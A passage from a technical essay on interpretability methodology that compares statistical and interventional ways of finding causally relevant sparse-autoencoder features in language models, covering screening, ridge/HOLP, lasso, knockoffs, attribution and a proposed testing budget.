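CorrSteer's intervention test gives an idea of how many false positives a screen lets through. On Llama-3.1 8B, Cho and colleagues tested the most positively correlated feature at each layer, and the share that passed varied widely between tasks:

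| Task | Features kept | Features tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 27 | 31 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 24 | 31 |
| Social bias, clear questions (BBQ) | 17 | 31 |
| Social bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 14 | 31 |
| Harder academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 5 | 31 |

Of the 155 top-correlated features, 68 failed, so the test does remove false positives, though it may not remove all of them. If the only requirement is that performance rises, an inert feature that changes a few answers at random will pass almost half the time.

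Testing features one at a time can also remove useful ones. On MMLU, Gemma-2 2B scored 55.5% when steered with every selected feature and 54.7% when steered with only those that passed the individual test. The difference is within the variation between runs, but removing features that help only in combination would also lower the score. On the ambiguous bias questions, though, dropping the features that failed raised accuracy from 62% to 66%.

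Cho and colleagues also steered with random features, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3%, from 52% without steering. This is well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, though they describe it as comparable to chance. The random features evidently stopped the model from giving usable answers. This control shows that arbitrary steering can do great damage, but it provides little evidence about whether low-ranked features contribute to correct answers in normal operation.

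Cho and colleagues could have tested for suppression by strengthening features with negative correlations. When suppression reverses a score, a helpful feature gets a negative correlation, so strengthening it should improve performance. The researchers only subtracted these features' directions. On MMLU, subtracting one feature made no difference, while subtracting one at every layer lowered accuracy from 52% to 49%. Subtracting one at every layer also lowered accuracy on the clear bias questions from 75% to 12%. Subtracting helpful features with reversed signs would cause this harm, but so would almost any large disturbance.

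The label is also a problem because a model can fail an exam question by giving its answer in the wrong format. In one run, steering raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D raised it to 55.4%. However, steering with only the features about subject matter gave most of the improvement, so format does not fully explain the gain.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tried to remove such confounds before intervening. They looked for features that predict wrong multiple-choice answers in two Gemma 3 models, using penalised regressions on many features at once rather than scoring each feature separately. They then excluded features that depended strongly on the wording of the prompt, the answer letter, the order of the answers or the text's topic and length.

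The selected features shifted the balance between right and wrong answers more than random active features did, and corrected more errors. But they rarely changed an answer, and the direction of their effect varied with the wording and order of the options. An adapted version of an earlier method, HalluSAE, caused larger shifts at the last token but did not significantly improve corrections, and 95.5% of its features failed the check for confounds. Ranking features jointly evidently does not exclude those that predict errors without causing them.

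None of these tests can bring back a unit that the screen has already dropped. Let $R$ be the set of causally relevant units, $S$ the units that survive the screen and $T$ the units that would pass the intervention test. The final list is $S \cap T$, so its recall is

$$\frac{|R \cap S \cap T|}{|R|} \le \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|}$$

The right-hand side is the recall of the screen alone. Suppose a dictionary of 16,000 features contains 40 relevant ones, and a screen keeps 100 features, of which 20 are relevant. A perfect test removes the 80 false positives and raises the relevant share of the list from 20% to 100%, but recall stays at 50% because the screen already discarded the other 20 relevant features.

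### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have intervened on every feature in a language model's dictionary and reported how many of the relevant ones a marginal screen would have kept. The existing studies cover low-ranked units only in limited ways:

| Study | Ranking | Intervention | Low-ranked units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antverg and Belinkov | marginal and joint | pushing by mean differences, zeroing | tested, but pushing barely moves those with small mean differences |
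| Liu and colleagues | four marginal scores | steering in sets | only within large sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | mutual information | steering singly and together | none below rank 30 at each layer |
| Munigety | selectivity for a name | removal singly and together | none |
| Miao and colleagues | frequency and correlation | removal singly, steering in sets | none |
| Arad and colleagues | no label | steering singly | random sample of the dictionary |
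| Khan and colleagues | activation frequency | steering singly | none |
| Cho and colleagues | correlation | steering singly and together | random sets |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | joint regression | removal and steering singly | a few random active features |

Studies usually test so few features because interventions are resource-intensive. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ranks features to get a small set of candidates for this reason. As a baseline, it steers random features from outside the top of its rankings. Such a baseline can show that a ranking is better than chance, but it can easily miss a small number of important features. In the example above, the screen discards 15,900 features, including 20 relevant ones. Five random features from this group would include a relevant one less than 1%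 of the time, and 1,000 would miss all 20 about 27% of the time.

A full test may now be feasible for a small model and a single layer. A researcher who zeroes features needs to test only those active on each prompt. If about 100 features are active at the last token, 4,000 multiple-choice questions require 400,000 extra runs. Cho and colleagues' whole procedure took about nine minutes for 4,000 questions on one graphics card. At that rate, the extra runs would take around 15 hours. Strengthening each of 16,000 features on 200 questions would require 3.2 million runs, or about five days.

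The researcher would decide in advance how large an effect makes a feature relevant, then calculate the recall of each marginal score at several list lengths. For relevant features below the cut-off, a large effect with a score near zero or of the wrong sign would suggest suppression, especially if correlated features had opposite effects. A score clearly above chance but below those of many inert features would suggest masking. Removing features in groups as well as singly would help to find duplicates and backups, which self-repair can hide when features are removed one at a time.

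Researchers could first test the method on a toy model with known causes. Bal's audit used such a model and found a large difference between a good SAE and a degraded one. In the good SAE, removing a typical matched feature changed its target concept 169 times as much as the other concepts, while in the degraded SAE the typical ratio was zero. But Bal's concepts were independent, and a test for suppression would need concepts that often occur together and have opposite effects on the output.

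## Selection methods that take other units into account

Statisticians have developed several methods to improve a screen's recall by taking the other variables into account when scoring each one. Most can recover suppressed variables, but many handle near-duplicates worse than a marginal score does.

### A small example

Suppose refusal depends on four units. The weapons and history units have weights of 1 and −0.8 and a correlation of 0.8, as before. Two near-duplicate units respond to requests for instructions, and each has a weight of 0.3. They have a correlation of 0.999 with each other and are uncorrelated with the other units. A fifth unit responds to metal objects and has no effect on refusal, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with the weapons unit and, through it, 0.48 with the history unit. Noise brings the variance of the refusal score to 1.

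The table shows the values that each method approaches as the number of prompts grows, except in the last column, which gives the expected t-statistics when a regression on 4,000 prompts includes all five units.

| Unit | Joint weight | Marginal correlation | Weight given weapons | Ridge | Lasso | t given all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0.36 | – | 0.67 | 0.50 | 65 |
| History | −0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.51 | −0.30 | −57 |
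| Instructions A | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Instructions B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Metal | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal score ranks the two instructions units first and the history unit last, below the inert metal unit. In the t-statistics, however, the history unit stands out and the instructions units look negligible.

### Conditional screening

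*Conditional Sure Independence Screening* (Barut, Fan and Verhasselt, 2012) starts from a set of variables already known to be relevant. For each remaining variable, it fits a regression on the known set plus that variable, then ranks the remaining variables by the size of the added coefficient. ISIS is similar but finds its own starting set. In the example, conditioning on the weapons unit gives the history unit its full weight of −0.8 and reduces the metal unit's score to zero, so it corrects both suppression and masking by proxies.

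The known set does not always have to be relevant. In one of Barut and colleagues' simulations, all variables have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, five have weight 3, and a sixth has weight −7.5 and zero covariance with the outcome. Conditioning on five randomly chosen inert variables was enough to reveal the sixth. By the covariance formula, conditioning on any five variables reduces the remaining covariance between each pair from 0.5 to 0.083, because the five measure most of what all the variables share. The hidden variable's coefficient then goes from 0 to about −5.4, the largest in magnitude, while a remaining inert variable's falls from 3.75 to about 1.1.

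The sparse features in a dictionary may share causes of this kind, such as whether a prompt is code or prose. A few features that track document type could serve as the known set. Random features would not help with the history unit, because its suppression comes from one particular unit.

Hong, Wang and He (2016), in *A data-driven approach to conditional screening of high-dimensional variables*, found that the results of conditional screening depend heavily on which variables it takes as known. They repeated the simulation with 10,000 variables, 200 samples and a shortlist of 200 variables. When the relevant variables explained 90% of the variance, conditional screening kept all six of them in 93% of runs with a good known set and 62% with a poor one, while plain screening never kept all six. With a yes-or-no outcome, the rates for conditional screening were 48% with a good set and 10%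 with a poor one. Iterative sure independence screening (ISIS) kept all six in every run when the variables explained 90% of the variance, but in only 1% of runs when they explained half.

Like ISIS, this method still misses interactions, such as refusal when exactly one of two independent units is active. A researcher can instead measure association separately at each value of the known unit. In this example, the second unit predicts refusal perfectly among prompts where the first is active.

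*Model-free feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data conditional on some variables* (Liu and Wang, 2017) presents a score that takes known variables into account and also detects nonlinear relationships. In one simulation, a variable's effect was positive or negative depending on a known variable, and averaged zero. When selecting 16 of 1,000 variables, the method kept all the relevant ones in 99% of runs, compared with 1% for plain screening.

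Conditioning can also create false positives. If two units drive a third, conditioning on the third can give an inert unit a high score, as in the breakfast example.

### Ridge-type screening

Ridge regression needs no known set. It fits all the units at once and penalises the sum of the squared weights:

$$\hat b(r) = (X^\top X + rI)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ holds the activations, with one row per prompt, and $r$ is the strength of the penalty. Wang and Leng (2015), in *High-dimensional Ordinary Least-squares Projection for Screening Variables*, show that plain screening is one extreme of this formula. As $r$ grows, the ranking approaches that of $X^\top Y$, which contains the marginal covariances. As $r$ shrinks to zero with more variables than samples, the weights approach

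$$\hat b = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y$$

This method is called the high-dimensional ordinary least-squares projection, or HOLP. The inverse removes the extra influence of directions in which many variables vary together. The inverted matrix has only as many rows as there are prompts, so the computation takes on the order of $n^2p$ operations for $n$ prompts and $p$ features. With 4,000 prompts and 400,000 features, it takes about 6.4 trillion operations, which is 4,000 times as many as plain screening but still manageable on one graphics card.

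Wang and Leng tested HOLP with 10,000 variables, 200 samples and a list of 200. These are the shares of runs in which each method kept every relevant variable when the variables explained 90% of the variance:

| Simulated data | Plain screening | HOLP | ISIS | Forward regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden factors influence all variables | 1% | 99% | 35% | 99% |
| Many inert variables outscore the relevant ones | 0% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
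| Every pair has a correlation of 0.9 | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Three groups of five near-copies, all relevant | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

HOLP did at least as well as the others in all four settings, although it too failed when all pairs had a correlation of 0.9. Lengthening the list to 1,000 raised its success rate in that setting to around 50%. But in another of Hong and colleagues' simulations, plain screening succeeded in 74% of runs and HOLP in 6%.

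HOLP's guarantee does not require relevant variables to have substantial marginal covariances, but it does limit the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The two instructions units alone make this ratio at least 1,999, so dictionaries with near-duplicate features probably fall outside the theory. The simulation with near-copies suggests that the method can still work for such dictionaries, because ridge regression divides the weight between duplicates instead of assigning it all to one. *Conditional variable screening via ordinary least squares projection* (2019) combines HOLP with conditioning on known variables.

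### The lasso and forward regression

With the table's penalty of 0.1, the lasso keeps all four relevant units in the example and sets the metal unit's weight to exactly zero. But any penalty above 0.16 removes the history unit.

In *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression*, Genovese, Jin and colleagues (2012) study when the two methods can recover exactly the right variables from noise-free data. Marginal regression, which is another name for plain screening with a cut-off, succeeds if and only if every relevant variable has a larger absolute covariance with the outcome than every irrelevant one. If any of the relevant variables are correlated with one another, some set of large weights violates this condition.

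The lasso's main condition depends on the signs of the weights but not on their sizes. When an inert variable is regressed on the relevant ones, the coefficients must add up to between −1 and 1, after reversing the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative weight. This means that an inert unit's correlations with the weapons and history units may differ by at most 0.2. The metal unit's correlations differ by 0.12, so the lasso excludes it.

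The lasso is more fragile when the relevant variables are nearly collinear. In one of Genovese and colleagues' examples, three relevant variables have equal weights, and their pairwise correlations are −0.5, 0 and a third value that can reach about 0.87. When the third is 0.85, an inert variable violates the lasso's condition for exact recovery even if its correlation is only 0.05 with one relevant variable and zero with the others. Marginal regression still recovers the right set. But exact recovery is a stricter standard than recall, since one extra inert variable counts as a failure.

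Genovese and colleagues also show that if the weights are random and the correlations weak, marginal regression recovers the right variables with high probability. They argue that because it is far faster than the alternatives, it is the better choice even if it only performs as well as they do. The case for screening sparse features therefore depends partly on whether a network's weights resemble random draws. Exceptions to a rule, like the toy guns in the earlier example, suggest that they may not, because training can give opposite effects to features that occur together.

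Forward regression builds a list by repeatedly adding the unit that most reduces the unexplained variance. In the example, it first picks one of the instructions units, then weapons, then history. The other instructions unit now has an expected t-statistic of only 1.6. In a dictionary of 400,000 features, about 44,000 inert ones would exceed that by chance.

### Tests of partial correlation

Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis (2009), in *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models*, propose an algorithm called PC-simple that starts from plain screening and then prunes:

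1. Keep the variables that have a non-zero correlation with the outcome.
2. Drop any survivor whose correlation with the outcome vanishes after conditioning on some other single survivor.
3. Repeat with sets of two survivors, then three, until too few variables remain to form larger sets.

The algorithm removes proxies effectively. It removes the metal unit in the second step, because that unit's correlation with refusal vanishes after conditioning on the weapons unit. But it never restores a variable it has removed, so it cannot recover a unit lost to suppression. With a 5% significance threshold, it removes the history unit in the first step 95% of the time.

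Its guarantee assumes partial faithfulness, which means that if a variable's correlation with the outcome is zero given some set of other variables, its joint weight is also zero. Bühlmann and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one if the non-zero weights come from a continuous distribution, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. With a finite sample, near-cancellation is enough to make the method miss a relevant variable.

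Hidden variables can also make exact cancellation common. In one of their examples, $X_1$ and $X_3$ both influence $X_2$, and $X_3$ also influences the outcome. If nobody measures $X_3$, $X_1$ has a joint weight of −0.5 but a correlation of exactly zero with the outcome. A joint method would therefore keep $X_1$, even though it has no effect on the outcome and should be dropped if the aim is to find causes.

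*High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) makes the general point that any method starting from marginal regressions needs some assumption of this kind.

### Redundant pairs and group selection

A unit adds almost nothing to a prediction that already includes its near-duplicate, so a method that accounts for other units may drop it. In Wang and Leng's simulation with near-duplicates, ISIS and forward regression never kept all 15 relevant variables, while plain screening always did. Wang and Leng suggest weak signals as one possible reason for such failures, but the two methods failed just as consistently when the variables explained 90% of the variance, so redundancy is a better explanation.

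Some methods can drop both members of a pair. In the example with 4,000 prompts, the regression on all five units estimates each instructions unit's weight as 0.3 with a standard error of 0.19, and when one estimate is too high, the other is too low by almost the same amount. At the usual 5% threshold, at least one of the two fails in practically every sample, and both fail in about 28% of samples. A search through many units needs a stricter threshold, and at three standard errors both fail in about 84% of samples. PC-simple compares the pair before accounting for the weapons unit, which leaves more noise, and it drops both in about 63% of samples even at the 5% threshold.

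Dropping one of two duplicate units barely affects prediction. The unexplained variance stays at about 28%, but rises to 64% if both are dropped. Dropping even one can still mislead interpretability work, because removing only the unit that was kept may leave the behaviour intact.

The lasso often chooses arbitrarily between duplicates. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) distinguishes true redundancy, where one representative is enough, from false redundancy, where the correlation comes from the particular dataset and every variable should stay. Sparse features could easily show false redundancy, because features for two different concepts can look like duplicates if nearly every prompt that contains one concept also contains the other. More varied prompts would separate them.

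The usual remedy is to select units in groups. A researcher first clusters units by correlation, then tests whether each cluster as a whole improves the prediction. The group lasso does this by penalising the overall size of each cluster's weights, so that all the units in a cluster enter or leave the model together. The two instructions units then count as one group that explains 36% of the variance.

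Grouping loses resolution because the result is the same whether A matters, B matters or both do, and only interventions can distinguish these cases. The result also depends on the clustering threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would put the weapons and history units in one group despite their opposite effects. Their summed activations would have a correlation of only 0.19 with refusal, compared with 0.36 for the weapons unit alone, so the group needs a separate weight for each member.

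One compromise is to rank variables by general dominance, as Chang and Chen do. A variable's general dominance is the average gain in explained variance from adding it to every possible set of the other variables. The scores are 0.22 for weapons, 0.18 for each instructions unit, 0.12 for history and 0.03 for metal, so all four relevant units rank first. Calculating the scores exactly requires fitting $2^p - 1$ models, but Chang and Chen also describe an approximation that takes about as much computation as HOLP.

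### Knockoffs

None of these methods says how many of the selected units are false positives. Knockoffs are a way to control that number. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The study examined 512 sparse features as follows:

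1. Generate an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies must match the originals so closely in their correlations that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Fit one logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 variables.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the absolute weight of its copy from its own absolute weight. Call the difference $W_j$.
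4. Choose the smallest cut-off $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and keep every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

If a feature adds nothing once the others are known, its weight is as likely to be smaller than its copy's as larger, so the number of features with differences below $-t$ estimates the number of useless ones above $t$. If the assumptions hold, on average at most 10% of the selected features are false discoveries. The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed, which implies that at most 11 had differences of −0.158 or lower.

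Because the test compares features jointly, it can in principle find a suppressed feature and reject a proxy. But Enkhbayar tested only 512 of the dictionary's 32,768 features, chosen by average activation. Two of the ten highest-scoring features fired on only 5% to 7% of sentences, so this selection may well have excluded other informative but rare features. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt choosing features by activation. In a model that solves puzzles, removing the sparse features with the largest activations had no more effect than removing random ones.

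The guarantee also assumes that swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution. A sparse feature is never negative and is often exactly zero, while its copy varies continuously and can be negative, so swapping them does change the joint distribution. The true false discovery rate could therefore be above or below 10%.

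Near-duplicates weaken the test further. Enkhbayar's construction uses the same gap for every feature, and the smallest eigenvalue limits that gap. With standardised features, a single pair like the instructions units would make every feature correlate at 0.998 or higher with its own copy, so the regression could hardly distinguish the two.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the candidates carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second figure doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Selected features had differences 5.4 times as large as the typical difference among rejected features, but this is weak evidence because the method selects for large differences.

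The classifier was right on 77.4% of sentences, but it had been fitted to those same sentences. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for sparse features that match a visual concept, uses a better check. It sets aside 20% of the images and selects the smallest number of features, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the full dictionary's accuracy on those images.

Sentiment is also an input label, and Enkhbayar did not intervene on any feature, so even a perfect result would not show whether the model uses the selected features.

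### Search by gradient or intervention

Attribution methods avoid the problem of correlated units by using the network itself. For an output $f$, such as a refusal score, a gradient gives the approximate effect of zeroing unit $j$ on one prompt:

$$\Delta f \approx -z_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once. If the output were the weighted sum in the example, the gradients would equal the joint weights, including −0.8 for history and 0.3 for each instructions unit. Correlations between units would not affect these values, because each gradient is taken with the other units held fixed. Even units that always have the same activation would get separate scores, which regression cannot give them.

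But attribution can miss redundant units, which a marginal score would keep, and self-repair can distort its estimates.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares two rankings of sparse features in a study of deception. The first orders features by how well their directions match a classifier that detects deception from the activations. The second uses the model's gradients. The top features overlapped 10 to 100 times as much as expected by chance, but the two lists can still differ greatly. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, two random lists of 100 share 0.6% of their entries on average, so the actual overlap would be between 6% and 60%.

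Learned masks search for a set of units by intervening on many at once. To switch the form of the verb, De Cao and colleagues replaced the model's vector $h$ with

$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ marks the units to change, $b$ gives their new values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They trained both with a penalty on the number of changed units and another on changes to the model's other predictions. When they intervened only at the subject of the sentence, changing 5 of the 1,300 units switched the verb in 89% of cases.

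Learning a mask can find units that work only together, even if they don't correlate with a label. But like the lasso's penalty, the penalty on the number of units tends to exclude redundant ones. When De Cao and colleagues intervened at every word, the mask included three units in all 25 runs and three others in only 32% to 56% of runs, which suggests that some units can replace others. The method also learns new values for the units, so it finds units that can change the behaviour, including some that may not normally produce it.

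Whether a mask finds causally relevant units depends on its training target. *Decodability is Not Causality* also trains a mask over sparse features, but trains it to reproduce the classifier's output. The mask therefore shows which features the classifier relies on, and the model may use different ones.

### An order of work for a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has 4,000 prompts, a dictionary of 16,000 features at one layer, and enough computing time to intervene on 300 features or groups. No study has tested the whole sequence below on a language model, and the evidence for its steps varies.

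1. **Define an output score and split the prompts.** A continuous score, such as the log-odds of refusing, holds more information than a yes-or-no label. One part of the prompts serves for ranking, another for choosing the list length, and a third for interventions. *High-dimensional variable selection* gives a theoretical basis for a similar three-way split in regression.
2. **Rank every feature in three ways**, by marginal correlation, ridge weight and attribution. The first two rest on theory whose conditions sparse features probably violate. Researchers have checked attribution against interventions in language models, mostly for components other than sparse features.
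3. **Combine the top of each list.** Averaging the ranks could lose a suppressed feature, which scores well only by ridge and attribution, or one of two interchangeable features, which may score well only by correlation and ridge. This step rests on theory alone.
4. **Group near-duplicates**, for example those with correlations above 0.95. This also rests mainly on theory, though adding neighbours with similar directions improved steering in language models.
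5. **Intervene on about 150 groups and single features.** Zeroing a whole group avoids the problem of duplicates that replace each other, and raising its members one at a time then helps to tell them apart. Experiments on language models support testing components together as well as singly.
6. **Condition on the confirmed features and rank the rest again**, then test about 50 newcomers. Simulations and theory support this step, but there seem to be no published tests of it on sparse features.
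7. **Spend the last 100 interventions on random features** that fire on at least some prompts and are not on any list, like the baseline in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*.

Testing 300 features on 200 prompts each, once with the feature zeroed and once with it raised, requires 120,000 runs. At the speed of CorrSteer's procedure, that takes about four and a half hours on one graphics card. If none of the 100 random features has an effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the features outside the lists are relevant. In a dictionary of this size, that could still be as many as 470 features.
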